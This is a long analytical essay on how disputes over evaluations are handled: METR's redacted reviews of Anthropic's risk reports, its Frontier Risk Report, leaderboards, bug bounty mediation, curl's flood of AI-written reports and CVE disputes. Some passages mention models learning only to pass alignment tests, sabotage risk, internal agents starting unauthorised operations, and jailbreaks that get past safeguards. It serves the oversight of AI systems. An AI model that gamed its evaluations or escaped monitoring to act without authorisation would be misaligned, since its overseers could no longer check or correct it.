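Nobody had the job of deciding who was right about the threshold. Cotra had argued in September that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk was premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Even good scores on tests of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) are hard to interpret, since training may have taught the model only to do well on those tests. With standards this loose, an appeal body would have to rely mostly on its own judgment.

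### A parliamentary committee asks for the missing evidence

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

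Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because rival developers might learn from the material. That argument is weaker against Byrne's second request, since a committee that kept the material secret would not be a rival. The company might still worry about leaks, or about setting a precedent for other legislatures. Mowshowitz, for instance, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

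Anthropic's agreement gives outsiders a little reassurance, because its staff have seen the redacted evidence and could have objected. But Anthropic is the company METR assessed, so it can't serve as an independent check on METR's reasoning. Staff at both organizations could have made the same mistake, and METR says both were significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

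### How comments change a draft

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain more disagreement than the November assessment, and they show how a draft changes when the two sides exchange comments. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR asked for more evidence and received some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions.

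Revisions like these can be hard to interpret. The evaluator's criticism may have led the developer to fix a weak argument, or the developer's objections may have led the evaluator to soften a fair criticism. Either way, the final documents agree more closely than the drafts did, so a reader can tell which happened only by comparing versions or reading a record of the changes.

METR has since started to publish such records. In March 2026, it released separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how the reviews differ (METR, 2026). It did the same in May for another Anthropic report, from February 2026. The May case comes closest to a complete, documented dispute.

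In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. It also cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing response as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, for example, one such mistake would shift the share of "no" answers by five percentage points.

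METR also objected to the reasoning. Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research, but METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research before that point, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

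Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR wrote an updated review that anticipated them. METR published both reviews, which kept its original criticism public. It recommended that readers use the original because it covered the report as Anthropic had first submitted it, and it promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. The episode also shows why it matters whether a dispute is about a conclusion or the evidence for it. Anthropic's conclusion stood, but METR judged that the evidence Anthropic offered did not support it.

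METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A developer that summarises its evidence, instead of publishing it with passages blacked out, may never have to defend a redaction.

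### Broad powers, few redactions

The METR team that wrote the October review of another part of Anthropic's August report had started under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes, mostly to clarify the wording, and did not change any conclusion.

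Anthropic formally had more power over the October review than over the November assessment, but it removed far less from the October review. This is probably because the October review was lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on training data and internal measurements that competitors would want. As evaluators get deeper access, more of their best evidence will be material that the developer wants to keep secret, so disputes about redaction will probably become more common even if contracts get fairer.

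Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by listing what they removed. When a reader asked about METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, replied that METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers still had to trust METR on that point, but they knew roughly what was missing.

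### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement in early 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

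METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR used the information it was allowed to disclose to write one public report on the industry. METR's agreements did not give the companies the right to approve this public report. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly robust.

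The companies got a draft of the public report one week before publication. METR told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval, but it did make minor edits for accuracy and to add information. Developers could therefore raise factual objections before publication, but the contract gave them no way to block a verdict they disliked. Under some of METR's earlier arrangements, developers had the right to review and approve certain reports.

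METR acknowledged the weaknesses of this design. Each company could leave the project silently and for any reason until it had approved the release of any of its information. If a company withdrew after seeing a damaging finding in its private report, nobody outside the project would learn that it had taken part, and the published report would cover only the companies that stayed. A company could therefore avoid an unwelcome finding more completely by leaving than by winning an appeal.

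METR also did not tell readers about every redaction. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. It described some of the omitted material as interesting detail that supported its main claims.

The companies influenced the text even though they had no right to edit it. METR said it depends on good working relationships with developers, which affected both the silent exit option and how readily it pushed back on redactions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. METR lists these cases among the effects of its need to stay on good terms, though a careful evaluator might have dropped such claims anyway. It still stands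 by its conclusions.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from developers, and it needs their permission to see confidential information. A developer can withhold that permission next time, so it has some influence over an evaluator no matter who has the right to edit under the contract.

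The three sets of terms compare as follows:

| METR publication | What the developer could do before publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Withhold its non-public information, comment on a draft, or leave silently at an early stage | METR removed some supporting detail, made minor edits and dropped some unflattering claims |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
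| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and the main conclusions stayed |

### Common standards and government testers

Because terms vary this much between projects, readers have to check each report to learn how much power the developer had. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set a common baseline with a standard, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, their access and what they disclose. A shared standard could also help evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that demanded a veto would be asking for an exception to a published rule.

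Government testers also depend on the cooperation of developers, who can decline to submit their models. The Foreign Office said in a written answer of 3 December that the UK's AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). But in September Ruberry had reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model for testing to a leading British AI safety institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). White said in her December letter that Anthropic valued its work with the AI Security Institute and looked forward to continuing it.

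A developer that refuses testing in this way has no result to dispute. It may be short of time or object to the terms of access rather than fear a bad result. As long as testing is voluntary, an evaluator can lose the chance to test a model even if it offers developers a fair hearing.

### Scorecards and leaderboards

Evaluators that rely on public information don't need a developer's permission, so they can design their own dispute procedure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford-led researchers on how much developers disclose about their models, let companies rebut draft scores before publication. Rebuttals are easy to judge because the researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company that thinks it deserves a point can name the indicator and show where it published the information.

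Companies have a reason to use this procedure only to claim points they were denied. Suppose a draft gives a company the correct total of 60, but wrongly denies it five points and wrongly awards it five others. If the company successfully claims the five missing points and says nothing about the others, its score rises to 65. The total is now less accurate, even though each correction was right. The researchers can avoid this by rechecking some of the points a company was awarded whenever they recheck the ones it was denied.

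MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, lets competitors challenge one another's results before it publishes them. MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own equipment and submit the results. They can then examine other submitters' entries and file objections. A review process settles any objections the companies can't resolve among themselves.

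This gives rival chip makers a strong incentive to report a false pass. A chip maker gains nothing by admitting that it broke a rule to get a faster time, but its rivals have engineers who can spot the violation. The same incentive could also produce frivolous objections, and MLPerf results are easier to check than those of most AI evaluations because speed is relatively simple to measure and submitters can inspect the evidence. A competitor could not inspect Anthropic's confidential training data this way, because the redactions were meant to keep it from competitors.

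Every Eval Ever, a shared public database of evaluation results, takes a third approach and keeps conflicting results side by side. It held more than 200,000 results by May 2026. Each record stores a single evaluation run, including who ran it, which model they tested and with what settings (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, *Every Eval Ever*, 2026). It also shows whether the evaluator was the developer or an independent party.

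The database's main example of a conflict is LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta. Evaluators have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for it on MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam. The gap of nearly 15 points came from using different harnesses. Keeping only the latest score or averaging the two would hide the cause. Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records, with accompanying data that shows how they differ.

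Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody can alter it. If it contains an error, they add a correction or retraction, so readers can see both the old result and the reason for the change. The database can also flag a result as disputed, for example because the evaluator used an outdated harness. The flag lets readers know about an objection before anyone has decided whether it is right. If contributors can't agree, the core maintainers decide.

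These rules suit disputes over configuration, where both scores may be accurate. For example, such a database could hold both scores from the argument between OpenAI and ARC Prize over GPT-5.6 Sol, each with its settings. It is less useful to a developer that thinks a grader marked correct answers wrong, because contributors don't have to include individual answers and grades. The database also accepts records with some settings missing, because stricter rules would shut out many existing results. So a developer might find its model's score in the database without enough information to challenge it.

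Commercial leaderboards raise the same questions, and buyers rely on them. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains some choices that a developer might want to contest. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. But it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers.

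The developer of an open-weight model could object that its customers normally run the model with such a classifier, so the score describes a product few of them use. Artificial Analysis could reasonably answer that the test simulates what a motivated attacker could do, and an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. Both sides would be right about the facts, but they would disagree about whether the index should describe typical use or deliberate misuse.

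Artificial Analysis has avoided some disputes by limiting its index, for now, to harms that almost everyone condemns. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and other subjects on which the correct response is a matter of judgment. Developers could still dispute the formula, which gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses too often could outrank one that makes fewer mistakes in total, and the lower-ranked model's developer might call that unfair.

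A developer who disputes an evaluation can write to the tester or publish its own figures, as OpenAI did with ARC Prize. But the tester decides whether its own method was fair, and readers may hear only about the complaints that one side chose to publicise. A public log of objections and replies would take little work and would also help the tester, because developers with the same complaint could see how the tester had ruled before.

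### What developers do after an adverse finding

Developers may have little reason to dispute a finding if they can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports on leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a safety hazard under the leading developers' own published frameworks.

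Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding government action for only one.

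The 86% figure combines findings that developers ignored with others that they may have fixed privately, fixed without crediting the evaluator, or rejected for good reasons. Even a detailed public rebuttal would count as no response, because a rebuttal is not a mitigation. METR's November assessment presents a similar problem, because outsiders know that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions but can't see most of the evidence behind them.

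Researchers at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. A duty to respond would do the most of these to bring disputes into the open. A developer that received a serious finding would have to document a fix or explain why it thought the evaluator was wrong, and the evaluator could then answer a specific objection.

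## How do bug bounties settle disagreements over a report?

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders, called finders, who privately report security flaws in its products. Many companies run their bounties on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host the reports and can supply staff to check them. Companies and finders often disagree about whether a flaw is real, how serious it is or how much to pay for it, so the platforms have written procedures for these disputes.

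In a bug bounty, the company judges a report about its own product and the finder may object, which reverses the roles in AI evaluation. A company that wrongly rejects a report treats a flawed product as sound, which is a kind of false pass. Unlike most false passes in AI evaluation, this one gives someone a reason to dispute it, because the finder goes unpaid.

### One report from submission to closure

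Suppose a finder notices that changing one digit in the web address of an online shop's invoice brings up another customer's invoice. The finder submits a report with the exact steps and a screenshot. A triager, who sorts incoming reports, follows the steps to check whether the problem recurs. If the shop uses HackerOne's triage service, HackerOne's staff do this first and the shop's security team reviews the result. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, says in its handbook page *HackerOne Process* that engineers should "trust but verify" HackerOne's work.

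The triager also looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and checks that the invoice page is in scope, meaning that the company's rules cover it. The next step is to rate the flaw's severity. GitLab's engineers score it from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Many companies publish a table listing the payment for each level of severity. At Google, which receives around 200 reports a week, a panel sets the reward according to the severity and impact of the underlying bugs. Finally, the shop repairs the page, may ask the finder to confirm the repair, and closes the report.

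The company can also close a report at an earlier step. HackerOne's *Report States* lists five closing statuses, each with its own effect on the finder's reputation score:

| Status | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The flaw was real and the company has fixed it | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but the company will not act on it | 0 |
| Duplicate | The company already knew about the flaw | +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report |
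| Not Applicable | The report shows no valid, reproducible problem | −5 |
| Spam | The report describes no real vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

If a company closed every invalid report as Not Applicable, about 42% of a finder's reports would have to be valid to keep the finder's score from falling. But a report closed as Informative doesn't lower the score, so the penalty for submitting doubtful reports depends on how strict the triager is.

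The "Informative" status is also vague. Companies use it for reports outside the scope, issues they have already disclosed and risks they have decided to accept. A finder who doesn't know which of these applies can't tell whether to argue about the rules or about the danger. Bugcrowd gives finders more specific reasons to dispute. It has separate statuses for reports that are out of scope, not reproducible or not applicable. According to Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses*, a company that calls a report out of scope should point to the specific line in its rules, and one that calls it a duplicate must identify the original.

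Bugcrowd also doesn't let a company mark a report as a duplicate of a flaw it has already resolved. If the flaw can still be exploited, the repair has failed, and the new report can earn a reward.

### What a finder can do about a rejection

The finder can first reply on the report, ideally with better proof. If the shop's triager saw only an error page, the finder might add a video or point out that the flaw appears only when the user is logged in. Bugcrowd has a formal version of this, a button described in its *Request a Response*, which lets a finder ask the company or Bugcrowd's triagers to re-evaluate a decision. Bugcrowd allows only two such requests per report, including withdrawn ones. When it introduced the feature, it promised answers within 48 to 96 hours.

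Bugcrowd is also testing a formal appeal, described in *Making an Appeal on a Submission*. A finder can contest a report's status, priority or reward once, within a year of submitting it. A senior engineer who did not handle the original report reviews the case, and the finder sees either "Appeal granted" or "Appeal denied". However, the company makes the final decision on whether to fix a flaw, so a finder could presumably win an appeal about severity and the flaw could still go unfixed.

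HackerOne offers mediation, and the grounds in its *Hacker Mediation* mostly concern broken promises by the company. A finder can complain that the company paid less than its published minimum or removed a website from scope after receiving the report. A finder can also argue that a decision is out of line with broad industry standards. HackerOne then asks the company to make its best effort to resolve the matter within three business days. If that fails, HackerOne reviews the evidence and decides how far to press the company.

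HackerOne won't mediate a report that closed more than three months ago, and it requires the finder to have positive "signal", a measure based on how past reports turned out. The signal requirement keeps out people who submit junk, but it probably also keeps out a newcomer whose only report the company wrongly closed as Not Applicable, because that decision lowers the newcomer's signal.

Other arrangements also steer disputes towards the platform. GitLab's support staff do not offer second reviews, and GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* directs unhappy finders to the original report and to HackerOne's mediators. Immunefi's *Mediation* describes a more hands-on process, in which that bounty platform asks the two sides to stop talking to each other directly and, if they disagree on a technical point, has one of its own triagers assess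 it.

### Does mediation bind the company?

Mediation mostly does not settle disagreements over a bug bounty report. In an older version of its guidance, preserved on another site as *Hacker Mediation*, HackerOne acknowledged that it can't "override a security team's assessment". Its current guidance for companies, *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, gives mediators a little more power. If a company uses HackerOne's triage service and the finder has a good case, the mediators can bring in a triager to change the report. So HackerOne can correct its own triagers' mistakes, but when the company's security team made the decision, it can generally only recommend a different one. In the terms used for AI evaluation, mediation is always a dispute, but it is also an appeal when HackerOne can change the result.

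HackerOne can also choose to pay the finder from its own Make It Right Fund when it believes that someone handled a report incorrectly. The payment doesn't make the company fix anything, so the shop's customers could still see one another's invoices.

HackerOne has a commercial reason not to press companies too hard, because they are its customers. But it also needs skilled finders, and it warns companies that the best finders choose programmes known for fair treatment.

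Neither version of the guidance gives the number of mediation requests or the share that finders win. HackerOne reports that most requests come from finders who did not get an answer within the promised time. Many of these cases may therefore involve no disagreement about the flaw, and companies could prevent them by replying sooner.

If mediation fails, a finder may want to go public. HackerOne's *Report actions* explains that a finder can request disclosure through the platform once a report has closed. Publishing is the finder's strongest means of pressure, and it lets other experts judge the decision. But if the company was wrong to reject the report, publishing also gives attackers the details of a real vulnerability.

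### curl and the flood of AI-written reports

All these procedures depend on companies having time to read what finders send. curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, shows what happens when they don't. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion (*The pressure*, daniel.haxx.se), but in September 2025 its security team had only seven members and was receiving three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

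curl ended its bounty on 31 January 2026, a decision Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Since 2019 the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. In earlier years over 15% of reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. The team had gone from reading fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

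Stenberg blamed AI-generated "slop", a general decline in the quality of human reports, and finders who argued at great length for a finding but did nothing to help fix it. Disputes that take little effort to raise can therefore hurt triage as much as reports that take little effort to write. LWN, an open-source software news site, described the measures he had tried first. He asked finders to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped only a little.

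Stenberg suspected that the rewards attracted bad reports. But money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails.

Reports dropped sharply after the bounty ended, but curl had also moved its reporting system from HackerOne to GitHub, so it is hard to say which change caused the drop. The team found GitHub's system unsuitable, partly because it could not publish invalid reports and label them as invalid, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards. Within a few months it was getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate. In October, about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. A full week at that pace would bring about 20 times as many reports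 as a typical week in September 2025.

By then the reports were much better. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, and many came with working code that triggered the problem. If curl had dealt with the flood by rejecting reports written with AI, it would have ignored real vulnerabilities.

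Google, by contrast, said that the vast majority of automated submissions to its open-source bounty were not valid, and it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities there on 1 October 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google still paid for valid reports and curl did not, which fits Stenberg's theory that money attracts junk. But the two may also count invalid reports differently, because a report of a harmless bug is invalid if reports are judged on whether they describe a vulnerability. In July, GitHub had responded to its own flood of reports by running separate public and private bounties, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

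curl chose to do more of its triage in public. Since 26 October, finders have had to report flaws of low or medium severity openly, and only the more serious ones stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, estimated that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He accepted that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws, but hoped that outsiders would help assess reports and check the repairs.

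The change also gives finders a simple way to dispute a decision. A maintainer labels each new report as under assessment, and anyone can comment. The team then labels it as a low or medium vulnerability, or as not a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, promised that the team could reassess any label if someone made a reasonable and convincing argument. The same team still makes the decision, but everyone can read the objection.

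### Forty-five findings and five vulnerabilities

The first large test of this system came from an AI developer. Anthropic scans important open-source projects for security flaws, and curl's maintainers had asked to take part. On 5 November they received a message disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' decisions:

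| Decision by curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was right 91% of the time if any real problem counts, and 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count. The completely wrong finding had the issue backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The two sides mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about how unlikely a problem has to be before it no longer counts as a security risk.

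Part of the gap came from curl's standard, which had recently become stricter. Stenberg has argued that many AI-discovered problems depend on strange combinations of options that no real program would use, and that treating them as vulnerabilities creates work without protecting anyone. The argument is sensible, but his team is overworked and benefits from rejecting reports. The temptation to do so is limited because outsiders can read all 45 assessments, and a finder can seek a public vulnerability record elsewhere if curl refuses to issue one.

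The 45 findings also show a risk of using AI to triage. A triage model that drew the line where Anthropic's scanner did would have confirmed nine times as many vulnerabilities as curl's maintainers did. GitLab already automates part of its handling of medium- and low-severity reports, with engineers responsible for making sure each one gets proper attention. Software can plausibly do much of the work of running a proof or searching for duplicates. Deciding what counts as a vulnerability is harder, and Stenberg thinks AI systems are still bad at it, though he says human finders are too.

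AI-written text now appears in disputes too, and HackerOne asks finders not to paste long AI-generated descriptions of a flaw's possible impact into mediation requests. If arguing takes a finder no effort, limits like Bugcrowd's two requests per report become more important.

### What an AI evaluator could borrow

An evaluator could fairly easily copy the clearest parts of triage. It could give every objection a fixed status and a specific reason, and send a repeated objection to someone who did not make the first decision. It could also pay outsiders to find mistakes, as Scale AI did for Humanity's Last Exam, and a bounty for false passes would be especially useful.

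Bug bounties work partly because the person who finds a flaw can prove it. For example, anyone with access to a shop's website can change a digit in the address and see what appears. In AI evaluation, the proof is often in logs or confidential data that outsiders can't see, so open triage like the curl project's would require much wider disclosure.

The balance of power also differs between bug bounties and AI evaluations. A finder is often one person with little leverage over the company, so bounty procedures mainly need to protect the finder from being ignored. AI developers already control evaluators' access, so giving developers a finder's rights without also protecting evaluators would help the side that has more power.

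### When the flaw is an AI model's behaviour

Someone who reports a fault in an AI model is in much the same position as someone who reports any other bug, but triage is harder. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, works 5% of the time. A triager who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work and might close the report as not reproducible. The triager would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The finder can avoid this dispute by reporting how often the prompt worked and under which settings.

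Duplicates are also hard to define. HackerOne allows a company to treat several reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all. A developer that blocks hundreds of different jailbreaks by retraining its model could therefore call nearly all of them duplicates. Under Bugcrowd's rule about failed repairs, by contrast, a reworded jailbreak that gets past the fix could count as a new flaw.

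The company and the finder may disagree about whether the behaviour is a flaw at all. A shop that shows customers one another's invoices can hardly claim that it meant to. But if a chatbot explains how to pick a lock, the developer might call the answer useful while the finder calls it dangerous, and repeating the test would not settle their disagreement.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a group of security, AI, law and policy researchers, argued in *Position* that the norms for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security. They want a standard report format and rules of engagement for researchers, so that companies can reproduce and triage reports more easily. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Finally,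 they propose a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects, because a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others.

Safe harbours matter for disputes because a finder who fears a lawsuit can't credibly threaten to publish. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets note that many developers' terms of service prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of these terms can deter useful research. Both co-authored the proposal and work for HackerOne, which would probably gain business if more AI developers ran bounties, but the legal risk they describe doesn't depend on that interest.

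Sharing reports could also help with disagreements about what counts as a flaw. If three developers fixed a behaviour and a fourth rejected the same report, the finder could point to the other three developers' fixes. A standard format would make these comparisons easier, though someone would still have to decide whether the fourth developer had a good reason to reject the report.

HackerOne has supported a flaw bounty for Anthropic. If that programme followed the platform's ordinary rules, a finder who disagreed with Anthropic's decision could have asked for mediation. Mediators would handle a complaint about a missed deadline or an underpaid reward as they would for any other software. A finder who thought Anthropic had wrongly dismissed a dangerous behaviour would have a weaker case, because mediators compare decisions with broad industry standards, and few of those are settled for AI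 flaws.

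## What happens when a vendor disputes a CVE record?

If a company rejects a finder's report, the finder can still request an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A CVE record is a judgment about a product, and the vendor, meaning the company or project that makes the product, may think the judgment is wrong. The CVE Program has a written procedure for contesting records. Some disputes end with the record being corrected or withdrawn. Others are never resolved, and the record stays public with a tag marking it as disputed.

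### What a record does and who creates it

Every record has an identifier, such as CVE-2024-11053, so that a vendor's advisory, a news story and a customer's security scanner can all refer to the same flaw. The record must name at least one affected product and give the flaw's type or cause. By January 2026 the catalogue held more than 300,000 published records, according to *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), an analysis by the network security company runZero.

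CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) create the records. There were 469 of them in August 2025, according to the CVE Program's newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2025). Many are vendors that create records for flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose agreed scope best fits the product gets the first chance to create a record. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root directs another CNA to create the record.

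A vendor that is also a CNA therefore makes the first decision about its own product, much as a company does in a bug bounty. Other vendors have less control. MITRE, the US organisation that acts as the programme's secretariat, is the "CNA of last resort" for products whose vendors haven't joined. MITRE prefers requests from the vendor, but it accepts one from the person who found the flaw if the vendor is unwilling or doesn't respond. The finder must state a good-faith belief that the flaw is real, and MITRE checks "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence. To save effort, the rules let a CNA of last resort skip notifying vendors that aren't CNAs, so a vendor may first hear of a record from its customers.

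A record creates work for those customers whether or not the flaw threatens them. Stenberg, who objects to treating far-fetched curl bugs as vulnerabilities, points out in *a CVE dispute*, a 2026 blog post, that each record about curl leads security teams all over the world to run checks and updates. If 100,000 teams each spent half an hour on one record, they would use 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's working time. curl's maintainers do almost none of this work. A commercial vendor could cite the same burden on customers as a respectable excuse for refusing a record that would embarrass it.

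### How a dispute moves upwards

The current dispute policy, version 2.0, took effect on 2 July 2025, according to *CNA Rules* (2025) by VulDB, a vulnerability database that is itself a CNA. In response to complaints that the old process was a "black box", the CVE Program issued clearer guidelines and official definitions of terms such as "adjudicator". The steps and deadlines described here date from version 1.0 (CVE Program, 2022).

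Suppose a researcher reports that a photo viewer crashes when it opens a damaged file. The vendor is not a CNA, so MITRE creates the record, which includes the researcher's claim that an attacker could use the crash to take over a computer. The vendor has tested the file and believes the program only closes. It sends its written reasons and evidence to MITRE, the CNA that owns the record. Anyone else who disagrees with a record may dispute it in the same way.

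The vendor in this example objects that the record is inaccurate. It could also object that the record is incomplete, for example because it gives too little information to reproduce the flaw. Sometimes both sides accept that a bug exists but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability, and the record can then carry a DISPUTED tag from the day it appears. A patch doesn't prove that the bug was a vulnerability, since vendors also fix harmless bugs.

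The CNA had three business days to acknowledge the dispute and five more to decide it. It could take longer if it told the parties, but if the extension went beyond 15 business days, the vendor could take the case to the next level. A CNA that agreed with the objection had to change the record. If it disagreed, or its correction did not satisfy the vendor, the vendor could escalate to the Root above the CNA, and then to the Top-Level Root, which supervises a group of Roots. Each level repeated the same steps.

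MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, each run a Top-Level Root. Google and Red Hat, a software company, are among the Roots under MITRE. A Root must clearly document the dispute in any record it assigns after an escalation, so that readers can see the losing side's objection. The Council of Roots is above them all and may take a case or decline it. If it declines, the Top-Level Root's decision is final.

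This is a real appeal, unlike most bug bounty mediation, because each level can change the result. It is less independent when MITRE created the record as the CNA of last resort, because the dispute then goes to MITRE's own Top-Level Root. MITRE has no commercial interest in the photo viewer, but to change the record it would have to admit its own mistake.

Correcting a record can also take much longer than creating one. GitHub's *How to request a change to a CVE record* advises people to ask the CNA for a change before starting a formal dispute. It notes that the rules set a 72-hour limit for creating records about flaws already public, but no limit for changing a record. Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023), a security firm that monitors WordPress add-ons, tried the first version of the policy on a record that lacked the details needed to check it. The firm suspected that the vulnerability had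 never existed, and afterward it called the process broken.

### The DISPUTED tag

A successful dispute can lead to the record being corrected or rejected. A rejected record keeps its identifier, but the CNA marks it as withdrawn and must explain why, for instance because no vulnerability exists or another record already covers the same issue.

The remaining outcome is the DISPUTED tag. Under the 2022 policy, a CNA of last resort added the tag and the reasons for it when the objection was valid but the issuing CNA would not change the record. The record stays published under the same identifier. *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE, explains that the tag can be temporary or indefinite. The tag shows readers that the record is disputed but doesn't settle the dispute, much like the disputed flag in a shared database of AI results.

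An email archived by MITRE (2017) proposed something similar years earlier. Its author wanted each dispute to appear with a short reason, such as "crash only", and the name of whoever had raised it. Users of the catalogue could then carry on, or treat disputed records differently if they wanted to. The current rules require an explanation with every tag, and members of the CVE Program must show both the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. Outsiders don't have this duty, so they can copy the catalogue into their own products without the explanation.

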